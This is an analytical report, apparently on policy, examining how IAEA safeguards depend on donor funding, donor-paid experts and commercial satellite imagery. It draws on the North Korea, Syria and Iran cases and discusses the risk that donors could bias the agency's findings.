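The IAEA first asked for an informal visit by officials, which it considered less dramatic than a special inspection, its formal procedure for demanding access. It had never used that procedure at an undeclared site. In January 1993 an IAEA mission to Pyongyang explained that the agency could not verify North Korea's declaration without clarification, notably through samples from the two sites. On 9 February the Director General formally requested access.

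The American images helped to persuade the Board of Governors. In an oral history published by the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former IAEA official recalled that the Board saw pictures of the waste area, then pictures of the same ground after North Korea had covered it with earth and grass and planted trees. The official said this was enough for the Board to approve the request for a special inspection.

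The images were evidence that someone had changed the ground, and their sequence made concealment plausible, but they could not show what lay underneath. The United States had chosen which dates to present, and the official's account describes pictures shown at a meeting rather than files the IAEA could keep and examine. The IAEA could vouch independently for the mismatch in its plutonium measurements, which did not depend on the images.

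Outsiders could check a small part of the wider American case. Doyle reported in *The Independent* that researchers at King's College London had bought commercial images of Yongbyon for £1,500 each. They compared one from 1986 with one from 1990 and saw a great deal of construction at the laboratory that American sources described as a hidden plutonium factory. This supported the claim that North Korea had built something large there, but it did not show what the building was for and left the claim about buried waste untested.

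North Korea agreed to keep discussing the inconsistencies but refused access to both sites, according to a report circulated by the United Nations. It said they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme. The Board called for full cooperation on 25 February and again on 18 March. On 1 April 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, according to the IAEA's history of the case. By then the dispute was largely about access, since the IAEA had measured a discrepancy and had a specific place to look for an explanation.

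A year later the US Congress urged the government to seek an arrangement that would let the IAEA fly surveillance aircraft and obtain satellite information more easily. The non-binding statement, which is still in the U.S. Code under *Bilateral and multilateral initiatives*, also called for a regular way for states to share intelligence with the IAEA without exposing their sources. These two aims can conflict, because a state that wants to protect its satellites has a reason to withhold the original file. Commercial satellites have since partly eased the problem, and 38 North used satellite images in 2023 to report new activity at the same waste site.

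### Dair Alzour, 2007–2011

Israeli aircraft bombed a building near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007. Within days Syria demolished what was left, bulldozed the site and put up a new building over the rubble, according to the Washington Institute (2008), an American think tank. On 24 April 2008 American intelligence officials told Congress and the press that the building had been a nuclear reactor. The IAEA received the American information that month, more than seven months after the attack.

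This delay ruled out the simplest check, because a new image of Dair Alzour could no longer show the building and inspectors would find another one in its place. At Yongbyon, by contrast, inspectors could have sampled the ground if North Korea had let them in. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, told the Board that the late information and the bombing had "severely hampered" the IAEA's work, according to Scoop's *UN Nuclear Inspector Calls On Syria, Israel To Fully Cooperate* (2008), a United Nations news report.

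The IAEA could still study older images. In November 2008, the IAEA (2008) concluded from commercial and other images that construction had begun in the 100 days between 26 April and 4 August 2001. Such a range usually means that the site was untouched in one image and under construction in the next. The images showed work continuing until August 2007. Those from before and just after the bombing suggested that the building might have had underground levels.

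Photographs taken on the ground were also in circulation. The IAEA described them as "said to have been taken" at the site, which shows that it was not vouching for their origin.

The days after the bombing were the hardest to check. Images from this period could show the exposed inside of the building before Syria buried it, but the IAEA could not find any for sale and had to rely on pictures from member states' satellites. Ynetnews reported that ElBaradei called the lack of commercial images "baffling". Some people suspected that Syria had bought them all, but Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's nuclear agency, dismissed this as "nonsense". The gap may have an innocent explanation, since few customers would have ordered pictures of a remote stretch of desert before news of the attack spread.

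Even then, the IAEA could not use the images freely. In November 2008 ElBaradei told the Board that the agency had only recently secured agreement to show Syria the images from shortly after the bombing, according to AFP's *IAEA to confront Syria with imagery of suspect site soon* (2008). He did not name the states concerned. An accused government must see an image to answer it properly, so a donor that controls who may see it also affects how fair the process is.

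The IAEA (2009) offered to share all its own images with Syria, as well as those from member states, but Syria declined. This weakens any complaint that the IAEA relied on secret evidence, though Syria would have seen only the member states' images that those governments had agreed to release.

The strongest evidence that the IAEA gathered itself came from samples its inspectors took during a site visit in June 2008, in which laboratories found uranium particles. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli missiles. The IAEA (2009) considered this unlikely because the particles' composition and shape did not match uranium used in munitions. The particles did not prove that the building had been a reactor, but no other government had selected this evidence for the IAEA.

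Scoop's *IAEA/Syria* (2008) reproduces a November 2008 cable about the IAEA's report, which American diplomats headed "multiple smoking guns". They cited technical analysis of the buildings and the water supply, and commercial images of what had happened while Syria was denying the IAEA access. In 2009 the IAEA still reported that the information from Syria did not allow it to determine what the building had been.

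Syria called the American allegation "ridiculous" and continued to describe the building as a non-nuclear military installation (IAEA, 2009). It said it had disposed of the debris, so inspectors could not examine it. The IAEA (2010) noted that Syria's statements contained little detail and that Syria had supplied no supporting documents.

In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (May 2011), the IAEA judged that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, called this the IAEA's best assessment of all the information it had. He said that Syria had had ample time to cooperate, and that whoever suspected the site should have reported it to the IAEA instead of bombing it.

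## How much the IAEA depends on donors and image suppliers

When investigating Syria, the IAEA could not find any images for sale from the days after the bombing, so it had to use images from member states. These were a small part of its evidence, but it could not get them elsewhere. A much larger donation, such as a year's funding for training, may matter less if another government would provide the money instead.

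The IAEA depends on a supplier to the extent that it would lose a capability if the supplier stopped and nobody could soon take over. Dependence is greater when the supplier provides a large share, when a few suppliers provide most of the total, and when a replacement would take a long time. Money is the easiest to replace, because one donor's euros buy as much as another's. A specialist may take years to train, and an image of a particular place on a particular day can't be replaced unless another satellite also photographed that place that day.

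### How much donors gave in 2022

According to GAO, the Department of Safeguards had $160.6 million from the regular budget and $27.4 million in voluntary cash contributions in 2022, so donors supplied about 15 percent of its cash. The IAEA's other departments got about 26 percent of theirs from donors.

The United States pledged $17.6 million in cash for safeguards, about 64 percent of the voluntary total, but accounted for only 105 of the 410 tasks, or 26 percent.

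The "effective number" of donors, calculated from these shares, shows how concentrated the support is. It equals one divided by the sum of the squared shares. If four donors each give a quarter of the support, the effective number is four. If one of them gives 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, it falls to 1.06, because the recipient in practice has a single donor.

For the 22 support programmes that existed in 2022, the squared task shares add up to 0.102, so the effective number of donors was 9.8. GAO doesn't break down the other donors' cash by country, but the square of the American cash share alone is 0.41, so the effective number by cash was at most 2.4. It would have been about 1.9 if one other country had given all the rest.

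GAO took the US cash figure from a State Department pledge letter and the total from the IAEA's annual report. Governments may pay pledges late, so the US figure may include money that did not arrive that year. If only $14 million arrived, for example, the US share was 51 percent and the effective number of donors could have been as high as 3.8.

In-kind support is harder still to measure. The United States valued its own at $13.1 million in 2022, but only some donors put a value on theirs. The US share of all voluntary support would be about half if the other donors' in-kind support was worth $20 million, and about a quarter if it was worth $80 million.

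Counting tasks avoids the problem of prices, but it gives a one-week course the same weight as an instrument that takes ten years to develop. It may also count a joint task once for each donor, since the national totals add up to exactly 410.

GAO has no later figures for the voluntary share. The 2026 regular budget gives nuclear verification €171.4 million, so donors would have to add about €29 million in cash to keep their share at the 2022 level. The Department wants more from them, and the IAEA's January 2026 priorities list more than 80 capabilities that need outside support. The 17 top priorities include the ability to keep drawing safeguards conclusions after a massive cyberattack or the loss of critical infrastructure, which is close to asking donors to keep the IAEA's core work running.

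### If the United States stopped paying

The United States funds safeguards through compulsory dues as well as gifts. In 2022 it paid $105 million in dues, a quarter of the regular budget, and 38 percent of that budget went to safeguards. The first row of the table gives the resulting estimate. The other figures are GAO's.

| American contribution in 2022 | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
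| Dues, safeguards part | About $40 million in cash | Inspections and other core work |
| Program of Technical Assistance to IAEA Safeguards | $13.5 million in cash, $4.6 million in kind | Staff and technical help that the IAEA requested |
| High Priority Safeguards Projects | $1.35 million in cash, $4.0 million in kind | Urgent and often unforeseen needs |
| Environmental Sample Analysis | $4.5 million in kind | Tests at American laboratories |
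| Ukraine Assistance Fund | $2 million in cash | Safeguards work in Ukraine |
| Excess Fissile Material | $0.75 million in cash | The IAEA's costs for safeguards at US Department of Energy sites |

The dues were worth more to safeguards than all the voluntary support, and more than twice as much as the voluntary cash. They also pay for inspectors, which voluntary support cannot do. The United States looks most dominant in voluntary cash, where it gives 64 percent, but that share therefore understates the damage it could do by not paying its dues.

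This is a current risk, because the United States has increasingly paid late and the IAEA was already short of cash in June 2026. Congress must approve both dues and voluntary contributions every year, and the American financial year begins nine months after the IAEA's, which makes delay more likely.

A quarter of the 2026 regular budget is about €110 million, or three months of spending. If that money arrived after the end of the year, other governments could not use donations to cover the shortfall in inspectors' salaries. They could presumably pay their own dues early, but that would only postpone the shortfall to the following year.

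If the United States kept paying its dues but ended all its voluntary help, inspections would continue. The first thing to stop would probably be the free work that American laboratories do on environmental samples. Seven American institutions, one of them run by the Air Force, belong to the network that analyses samples for the IAEA. The IAEA's own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and laboratories in other countries, including two that Australia provides, could take some of the American share, but results would probably arrive later. The network is already short of capacity, and the IAEA's top priorities for 2026 include replacing critical instruments and approving new laboratories.

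The IAEA would lose people more gradually. In 2022 voluntary cash paid for 35 cost-free experts and 24 junior professional officers in safeguards, who worked on subjects such as fuel cycle analysis and training. The junior posts usually last two years and the expert posts one to seven. If a donor honoured existing contracts but did not renew them, its people would leave as their contracts ended. The IAEA could advertise some of the posts to other donors, though a replacement might need months to learn the work.

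Donor support for new equipment would take the longest to replace. In 2007, the IAEA proposed a system that could check the large steel uranium cylinders at enrichment plants with no inspector present. Two American laboratories developed the necessary methods with American research money. After seeing their results, the IAEA made a formal request in 2013, and a prototype arrived in February 2022, 15 years after the proposal. If the United States had dropped out halfway, another donor could have built on the existing work, but it would have needed several years and a laboratory with similar skills.

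Much of this research takes place before the IAEA asks for anything. In the 2022 financial year, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, spent $35.8 million on research into safeguards technology, more than the $30.7 million that the United States gave the IAEA for safeguards in cash and in kind. The administration put its total indirect support, which also included training for other countries and advice to American reactor designers, at $103.4 million. This support fell to $89.8 million the following year. The IAEA has no claim on this money, and a cut might not affect inspectors for a decade.

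The other programmes could not easily take over the American tasks. France, Britain, Japan and Germany had 107 tasks between them in 2022, about as many as the United States had alone. They would have to double their effort, and they would still lack some of the necessary laboratories. Ending a programme with a few years' notice would do much less harm than ending it overnight, because the IAEA could use the time to move the most important tasks.

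### Longer commitments and company money

The "sustaining" donors the IAEA is looking for would reduce this uncertainty. A training manager who knows the money will last five years can hire a teacher instead of booking one course at a time.

But giving donors responsibility for whole areas could also make each area more dependent on one country. Suppose ten donors each contribute equally to ten areas. If one leaves, every area loses a tenth of its voluntary money and can probably cope. If each donor instead takes responsibility for a single area, the Department as a whole still has an effective number of donors of ten, but each area has only one. If the laboratory donor then left, the laboratories would have no voluntary money. The IAEA could limit this risk by finding at least two donors for every area and agreeing a notice period with each.

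The IAEA is considering a fund through which companies would support innovation projects, which would give it a wider choice of donors. Few of these companies would have a seat on the Board or a foreign policy, which is an advantage, but they would have commercial interests. A reactor designer wants the IAEA to find its design easy to safeguard, and a software company may hope that free use of its product will lead to a paid contract.

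Free software can also make the IAEA dependent on its supplier. If analysts store ten years of work in one company's format, switching to other software will be expensive, even if the company starts to charge. The agency could protect itself by insisting on open formats and keeping its own copies of the data.

Since 2021, the IAEA has signed agreements with seven organisations outside the support programmes, mostly research institutes and professional bodies. One is the Rosatom Technical Academy, which belongs to Russia's state nuclear company. A partner from outside government may therefore still be close to a government and to an industry that the IAEA inspects. GAO did not determine whether any of the seven had given money.

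### What satellite images can replace in Iran

Iran has become the main test of how well the IAEA can manage with images when it has little else. Before June 2025, inspectors worked in the country almost every day, according to the Arabic newspaper report *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). They stopped when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the IAEA had withdrawn them all by the end of the month. During the 12-day campaign, which the United States joined, the Director General used commercial images to describe the damage to the Board and the UN Security Council. In September, he reported in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the agency was still following developments through commercial images and open sources.

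Inspectors then regained some access. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that by 27 February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction that contained no nuclear material. Iran kept them out of all the facilities that had been attacked. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped.

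Since then, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr power plant, which they visited twice in the three months before the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, three of them at Bushehr. The IAEA has had no inspections at the other 19 and no reports on them from Iran, so satellite images are almost its only regular source of new information about them.

The images have been most useful for assessing damage. The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, describes several examples from the spring war. On 3 March, analysts saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz. They later found damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. On 27 March, Iran reported an attack on a plant at Khondab that had produced heavy water, and two days later analysts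 confirmed it when they saw severe damage there.

Satellite images have been less useful for explaining what people on the ground are doing. The vehicles that analysts saw in February around the tunnel entrance at Isfahan may have been removing enriched uranium or bringing concrete to seal the tunnels. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that normal safeguards were "untenable" in the circumstances. Analysts also saw activity at the bombed enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA acknowledged that it could not confirm the nature or purpose of this activity without going there.

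A satellite image cannot show how much uranium Iran has. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. According to *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, an Associated Press report published by PBS, the Director General warned that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. As of November 2026, the IAEA did not know where the material was.

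One of the missing facilities is an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location. Diplomats believe that it is in the Isfahan tunnels, but a senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown. Analysts cannot order a satellite image of the plant without knowing where it is, and if it is in a tunnel, an image would not show the machines inside.

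At most Iranian facilities, the IAEA now gets almost all its information from satellite images. But the images replace only a small part of what inspectors did, and the IAEA lost most of its knowledge when Iran and the fighting kept inspectors out. If it lost the images too, it would lose its best chance of noticing that something had changed.

### How governments can restrict commercial images

A satellite company needs a licence from its government. American companies have had to get theirs from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration since 1992. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, these licences let the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as "shutter control". Since 2020 the government has had to limit any such order to the smallest area and the shortest time necessary.

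The US government has never formally used shutter control, because it has had easier options. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, only one commercial satellite could take detailed images of the country. The Pentagon bought all of the satellite's available capacity, so other customers could not order new images even though there was no ban.

The US government can withdraw access to images it has bought for someone else. In 2025 it temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified images that the US had paid for, after President Trump paused aid and intelligence sharing. Ukraine could presumably still buy images itself, if it had the money and a supplier was willing. The IAEA would be in a similar position if a donor cancelled a licence, so contracts in its own name are safer.

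The IAEA's own contracts would not have protected it when Planet Labs began delaying its images in March 2026. The American company has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day. On 6 March it began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and the area to all of Iran. It said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to attack allied forces and civilians.

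On 4 April Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of the region, including those taken since 9 March. The company said the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do this, according to the Reuters report *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026). Planet would still release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest.

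It is unclear how many companies received the request. Vantor, another large American supplier, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. It already had its own controls in parts of the Middle East, which can limit who orders new images or buys existing ones. In March, Vantor and Planet had both said that no government had ordered their restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. A company with large government contracts may restrict imagery without being ordered to. Defence and intelligence was the fastest-growing part of Planet's business, expanding by more than 50 percent in 2025.

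Sam Lair, who studies nuclear proliferation at the James Martin Center, doubted the official reason. He told CJR that a two-week delay was enough to stop Iran from using images to choose targets, and he suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassing pictures. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation said in the Space.com article *'It probably will start a precedent'* that this appeared to be the first restriction on such a large region. The IAEA would have faced the same problem whatever the motive, because the restricted area included every nuclear site in Iran.

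Neither Planet nor the IAEA appears to have said publicly whether the agency lost access. The Khondab finding suggests that it did not lose all its images. On 29 March, Planet was delaying images of Iran by 14 days, but the IAEA already had one that showed damage from an attack two days earlier. It must have used another supplier or had special access to Planet's images. The Khondab finding is the latest image finding dated in the June report, and it came six days before the indefinite hold. The report is therefore little evidence of how well the IAEA could see Iran in April and May.

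Planet restored the images in early July. Кенер (2026) put the number at about 250,000 in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, an article on a Russian-language Israeli news site. But the restrictions may not be over. On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that images of the war were being held back at Washington's request.

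The United States was therefore the IAEA's largest donor, a party to the war, and the licensing authority for some of the satellites that could photograph the damage. This does not mean Washington was trying to obstruct the IAEA. Its request seems to have covered everyone's images of the region, and the IAEA's needs may not have come up. But because the IAEA has no satellites of its own, it can lose access to images through a decision unrelated to safeguards.

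A country can also ask satellite companies to restrict images of its own territory. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed companies to limit such images, because it feared that Russia would use them. Ukraine had a good reason, but a state with a hidden nuclear plant could give the same reason for a similar request.

### Other suppliers, archives and radar

The most obvious protection is to buy from companies in several countries. The IAEA already uses several suppliers, but for this purpose the number of governments that license them matters more than the number of companies. Suppose it bought the same number of images from each of five companies, four American and one French. Its effective number of suppliers would be five if counted by company, but only about 1.5 if counted by licensing government.

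Journalists who lost access to Planet's images quickly found alternatives. They bought images from the European company Airbus, used resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany, and used free images from the EU's Copernicus programme. CJR reports that Airbus charges low hundreds of dollars per image. The 19 Iranian facilities that inspectors cannot visit are in seven places. At $300 an image, a weekly picture of each place would cost about $110,000 a year, although images taken to order may well cost more. Even several times that sum would be a small part of the safeguards budget, so price should not be the main obstacle.

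Frequent coverage is harder to replace. If a state takes three days to move equipment out of a building, a company that photographs the site every day will catch the move if the weather is clear, but one that photographs it every ten days has only a 30 percent chance. A finding such as regular traffic at a tunnel entrance also needs many images, because a single picture of a lorry can't show how often lorries come.

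Other governments have their own reasons to restrict images. Airbus would not discuss its policy on the region with CJR, except to say that it complied with sanctions, export controls and international rules. Buying from Chinese companies would add suppliers licensed by another government, but in May 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying images to Iran. The IAEA might find it awkward to pay such companies, and some of its members would probably distrust their images.

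The restrictions may lead to more suppliers. After the United States cut off Ukraine in 2025, Vantor and other companies saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellite systems. The non-profit Common Space is planning a satellite outside American control for journalists and humanitarian groups, but it still has to raise the money and find a country to license it. If these plans succeed, the IAEA will have more choice in a few years, but they would not help it in a war that starts before then.

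Stored images are a useful second protection. If the IAEA has downloaded the original files, a supplier cannot easily take them back, and analysts can compare them with whatever they obtain later. During the blackout, reporters at *The Washington Post* similarly checked images Iran had released of damage to American bases against older Planet images and less detailed ones from Copernicus, and concluded that the Iranian images were genuine. In a separate search of the older Planet images, they found ten damaged structures that Iran's images had not shown.

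An archive can't show what has happened since its latest image, and the IAEA may not be able to add new images during a crisis. Vantor's controls can cover old images as well as new ones. Analysts who have only streamed an image from a supplier's computer may have no copy of it once the supplier ends their access. The IAEA would be safer if it regularly downloaded images of important sites before it needed them.

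Analysts can now use Planet's images from the spring to reconstruct what happened, but customers waited almost four months for the oldest ones. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month. A picture of lorries leaving Isfahan would be much more useful on the day it was taken than four months later, though images alone could never meet the one-month goal.

Radar satellites also offer some protection. The investigative group Bellingcat used data from the European radar satellite Sentinel-1 to map damage across Iran and the Gulf while Planet was withholding its images. The data are free, and Washington does not control the satellite. But Sentinel-1's images are much coarser than the best commercial ones. They can help an analyst notice that a large building has collapsed, but not count vehicles at a tunnel entrance.

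Radar images also take more skill to interpret than ordinary ones, and the IAEA still relies partly on donors for that skill. To become less dependent on American satellites, it may have to rely for longer on experts funded by other governments.

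## Whether donors can influence what the IAEA finds

Governments may be able to influence the IAEA by paying for experts it relies on. A donor could affect which capabilities the IAEA builds, whom it employs, what evidence it receives and what it concludes about a state. Each kind of influence has to be shown separately. When Canada paid for a radar specialist, it influenced the IAEA's capabilities and staffing. A government that shows the IAEA six satellite pictures out of 90 influences the evidence the agency receives. Neither example proves that a donor changed what the IAEA concluded about any state.

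### An argument for bias, step by step

The argument that donations bias the IAEA's findings runs as follows:

1. Donors choose which of the IAEA's requests to fund.
2. Their choices shape what the IAEA can detect.
3. What the IAEA can detect shapes which states it finds in breach of their agreements.
4. The IAEA's findings therefore follow the donors' interests.

There is good evidence that donors choose what to fund. The United States, for example, accepts only tasks that fit its government's goals. GAO found that IAEA officials base their requests on what they understand of each donor's interests, priorities and resources, so donors' preferences can also matter before the IAEA asks for anything. An official who expects every donor to refuse a project may never propose it, leaving no refusal for anyone to discover.

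Donors do not always get what they want, though. U.S. Mission UNVIE's *IAEA/Safeguards* (2009), a cable from the American mission in Vienna, describes that year's meeting between the Department of Safeguards and its largest donor, the United States. The American delegation asked why the Department had not given staffing a higher priority in its next budget proposal, and did not get a clear answer. The mission was also uneasy that the Department was writing its long-term strategy without involving member states.

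At the same meeting, the Americans listed five priorities for their own programme, all consistent with the IAEA's focus on undeclared nuclear activities. It is hard to tell from this consistency alone whether the donor influenced the IAEA or the IAEA influenced the donor. But the Americans took account of what the head of safeguards had said he wanted, so the IAEA had some influence on their priorities.

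Donors' choices affect what the IAEA can detect, but a general-purpose tool such as radar does not single out a country. Radar satellites pass over a donor's allies as well as its rivals, and an analyst who can interpret radar images of one country can interpret those of another. The IAEA decides which sites to examine. Radar helps most in cloudy places and in countries that keep inspectors out, but donors control neither condition.

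Other help applies more narrowly. A specialist who reads Korean is useful for only a few countries, and an instrument that detects signs of uranium enrichment won't reveal a secret plutonium plant. If donors readily paid to detect enrichment but never plutonium production, a state that chose plutonium would be less likely to be caught. A donor that wanted to expose a particular rival would therefore do better to fund narrow tools than broad ones. Outsiders can't easily check whether donors favor some requests in this way, because GAO's figures cover the tasks that donors accepted, not the requests they declined. A refusal leaves a gap only if no other donor steps in.

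Better detection does not produce findings by itself either. If a state has hidden nothing, a better detector has nothing to find, apart from false alarms. For any one state:

Chance of a reported breach = (chance of a breach × chance of detecting it) + (chance of no breach × chance of a false alarm)

Donated tools mainly change the chance that the IAEA detects a violation. Suppose ten of a donor's rivals and ten of its friends are secretly breaking their agreements, and the IAEA, using donated tools, catches six of the rivals but only three of the friends. All nine findings would be correct, but the rivals would seem to cheat twice as often as the friends. This bias is hard to notice because the missed cases remain unknown. To make innocent rivals look guilty, a donor would have to raise the rate of false alarms, which it could do more easily with selected evidence than with a better detector.

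A formal finding of non-compliance also requires a decision by the Board of Governors. Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, the Board decides most questions by a simple majority. Ten of its seats go to the members with the most advanced nuclear technology. The largest donors would probably have votes on the Board even if they gave nothing, so a vote that goes their way is weak evidence that their donations secured it.

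Showing that the IAEA's findings follow donors' interests would require evidence that donors favour tools aimed at particular countries, that other donors do not fill the resulting gaps, and that those gaps changed the findings. The conclusion also assumes that donors want the same things. They may not, since they include Russia and China, although American preferences matter most.

### What conditions on donations do to the IAEA's work

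Donors earmark a contribution when they restrict the money to a purpose they choose. Zhang and Inomata (2012) considered earmarking in *Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a wider review for the United Nations' Joint Inspection Unit. They interviewed IAEA officials, including the Director General and five of the six deputies, and surveyed staff online, with a response rate of 37.2 percent. They also approached 22 member states, but only a few were available to talk.

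Zhang and Inomata concluded that voluntary contributions were unpredictable and often came with restrictive conditions, which put the IAEA's programme at some risk. They report that spending from voluntary contributions across the whole IAEA fell by 12 percent between 2006 and 2008, then rose by 47 percent by 2010. Most of this money paid for technical cooperation, such as helping countries to use nuclear techniques in medicine, so the swings in safeguards spending may have been different. Their source for the point about restrictive conditions is the IAEA's own budget document, so it reflects the IAEA's view of its donors more than an independent measurement.

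The review is reasonable evidence that earmarking affects which projects the IAEA can carry out and how far ahead it can plan. It did not examine whether earmarking affects conclusions about states, which would be much harder to study. To test whether donors have skewed a development agency's work, a researcher can compare how much money each country received before and after the donors added conditions. But an inspectorate mainly produces judgements, and to tell whether donors had skewed those, the researcher would need some idea of what a fair judgement would have been.

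One way to test for bias would be to compare the questions the IAEA asked each state before and after it began using a donated tool. If the extra questions went mainly to the donor's rivals, and differences in nuclear activity could not explain why, bias would become a plausible explanation. The IAEA keeps most of the necessary records confidential, so only the agency or an auditor with special access could run this test.

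### The rules that protect IAEA staff

The Statute forbids the Director General and staff to seek or receive instructions from any source outside the IAEA. Each member state also promises not to try to influence them in their duties, though the article containing this promise sets no penalty for breaking it. In the IAEA's *Oath of Office*, the Director General swears not to accept instructions from any government. The IAEA also expects its staff to resist political pressure when they make decisions.

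The Board does not count as an outside source, because the Statute puts the Director General under the Board's authority. Governments acting together through the Board can therefore give instructions that no government may give alone. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, made the same distinction in an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, saying that member states fund the IAEA and instruct its Director General, but that the Director General and Secretariat must themselves remain impartial.

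The Statute is less strict about donations. A member that supplies nuclear material to the IAEA may not choose which project uses it. This restriction does not cover services and equipment, so a donor may pay for one project and refuse another. The IAEA may acquire its own equipment if others offer it only on unsatisfactory terms, but this right is of little use without money. When the IAEA recruits staff, it must also give "due regard" to members' contributions, although competence and integrity come first.

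The Department's working methods add some protection. IAEA staff write the requests for help, which makes it harder for a donor to push a tool designed to embarrass a rival. Inspectors paid from the regular budget take the measurements in the field. Aparo, who was then head of safeguards, explains in *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification* that inspectors and technical staff evaluate the information together. An analyst who exaggerated a finding would therefore have to convince colleagues who had other evidence about the same state.

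Evaluation by a team works less well against omissions. If an analyst notices a new building and doesn't mention it, the rest of the team may never learn of it. The IAEA could reduce this risk by having a second analyst, paid from another source, examine a sample of the same images.

### How far the rules cover donor-paid staff

The ban on outside instructions also covers cost-free experts and junior professional officers, because they are IAEA employees. *Cost-Free Experts and Junior Professional Officers* (2017), from the Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support, sets out the American rules for them. Donor-paid staff have the same rights and responsibilities as regular staff, but they may not manage other people, sign on the IAEA's behalf or act as inspectors, though they may take part in inspections.

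Under these limits, a cost-free expert cannot issue a conclusion alone but can still write the analysis that colleagues use to reach one.

A government can pay an expert through the IAEA, pay the expert directly, or share the cost with the agency. The United States normally pays through the IAEA. Direct payment ties the expert more obviously to the government, but in all three cases the expert knows which government will decide whether to keep funding the post.

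The donor also has a large say in who applies. The American project office at Brookhaven National Laboratory tries to find at least three candidates for each post and normally considers only US citizens. The IAEA presumably makes the final choice, as it did with the British experts, but it chooses from a list compiled by another government's office. Brookhaven also tells applicants for junior posts not to mention any security clearance in their documents. The reason may be innocent, such as protecting the applicants, but it means the IAEA can't tell from an application whether the candidate has a clearance.

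Once the expert starts, the project office should receive a work plan, and the Department sends the office quarterly progress reports. A donor can reasonably check that its money is producing something. A report that the expert has finished a piece of software reveals nothing sensitive, but a list of the sites the expert has studied would show the donor what the IAEA was investigating. The American rules don't specify what the reports may contain, although the Statute separately forbids staff to disclose confidential information.

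Experts may also be thinking about their next job. The United States appoints them for two years at first and normally for no more than five. Someone who hopes to return to an American government laboratory may not want to annoy American officials, even without any instruction from them. But experts also have a reason to please the IAEA, because it might hire them. In 2008 the United States sponsored 28 experts and junior officers, and in the year to summer 2009 the IAEA hired four US-sponsored staff into regular posts.

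The IAEA requires many of its regular professionals, not just donor-paid staff, to leave after a fixed period, in their case five or seven years. Zhang and Inomata list weaker loyalty as a possible drawback. The Department of Safeguards is less exposed to this risk than the rest of the agency. In November 2011, 54 percent of its professionals held long-term appointments, compared with 18 percent in the four departments that handle nuclear energy, nuclear science, safety and technical cooperation.

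Many donor-paid posts give their holders little chance to affect a finding. In late 2010 the International Safeguards Project Office was recruiting for four cost-free posts, all in computing, including one for an expert in recovering systems after a disaster. The risk of influence is greater in the smaller number of posts whose holders interpret images or write assessments of states.

Published staff figures make it hard to see how many people donors pay for. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) puts North America 31 people short of the number its regular-budget contribution would justify, but the count covers only regular-budget posts. The 2009 report of the same title stated that it left out cost-free experts. The United States can therefore look under-represented in figures that omit the staff it sponsors. The 2025 report does list 57 junior officers whom governments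 paid for across the IAEA over two years, and member states can find general information about donor-paid staff on an online portal.

No published audit appears to have compared the work of donor-paid analysts with that of regular staff. GAO examined what donors provide and what makes safeguards harder to carry out, but not whether donations change the IAEA's conclusions. The IAEA (2023) reported that its internal auditors had worked free of external influence the year before, but this assurance did not cover safeguards analysts. In its 2025 *EU Statement*, the European Union encouraged the IAEA's oversight office to keep examining how the agency raises money. That office could also review a sample of assessments by donor-paid staff.

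### What changed when UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM

In Iraq, the United Nations used an inspection body that relied on staff lent by governments, then replaced it with one that employed its own. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Richard Clarke, an American official who helped to plan UNSCOM, wrote in a memoir cited by SourceWatch that his plans included equipment from allies and expert staff from the United States and Britain.

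Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries. According to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament, the Foreign Office recruited and managed all the British personnel serving with the weapons inspectors and paid for most of them. Since 1991 it had supplied 286 people from the armed forces, other government departments, industry and universities, as well as 14 of its own employees. The total includes people who worked with the IAEA in Iraq, so the nuclear inspections there probably also relied partly on government-paid staff. The inspections in Iraq were a special operation for the Security Council, not ordinary safeguards work.

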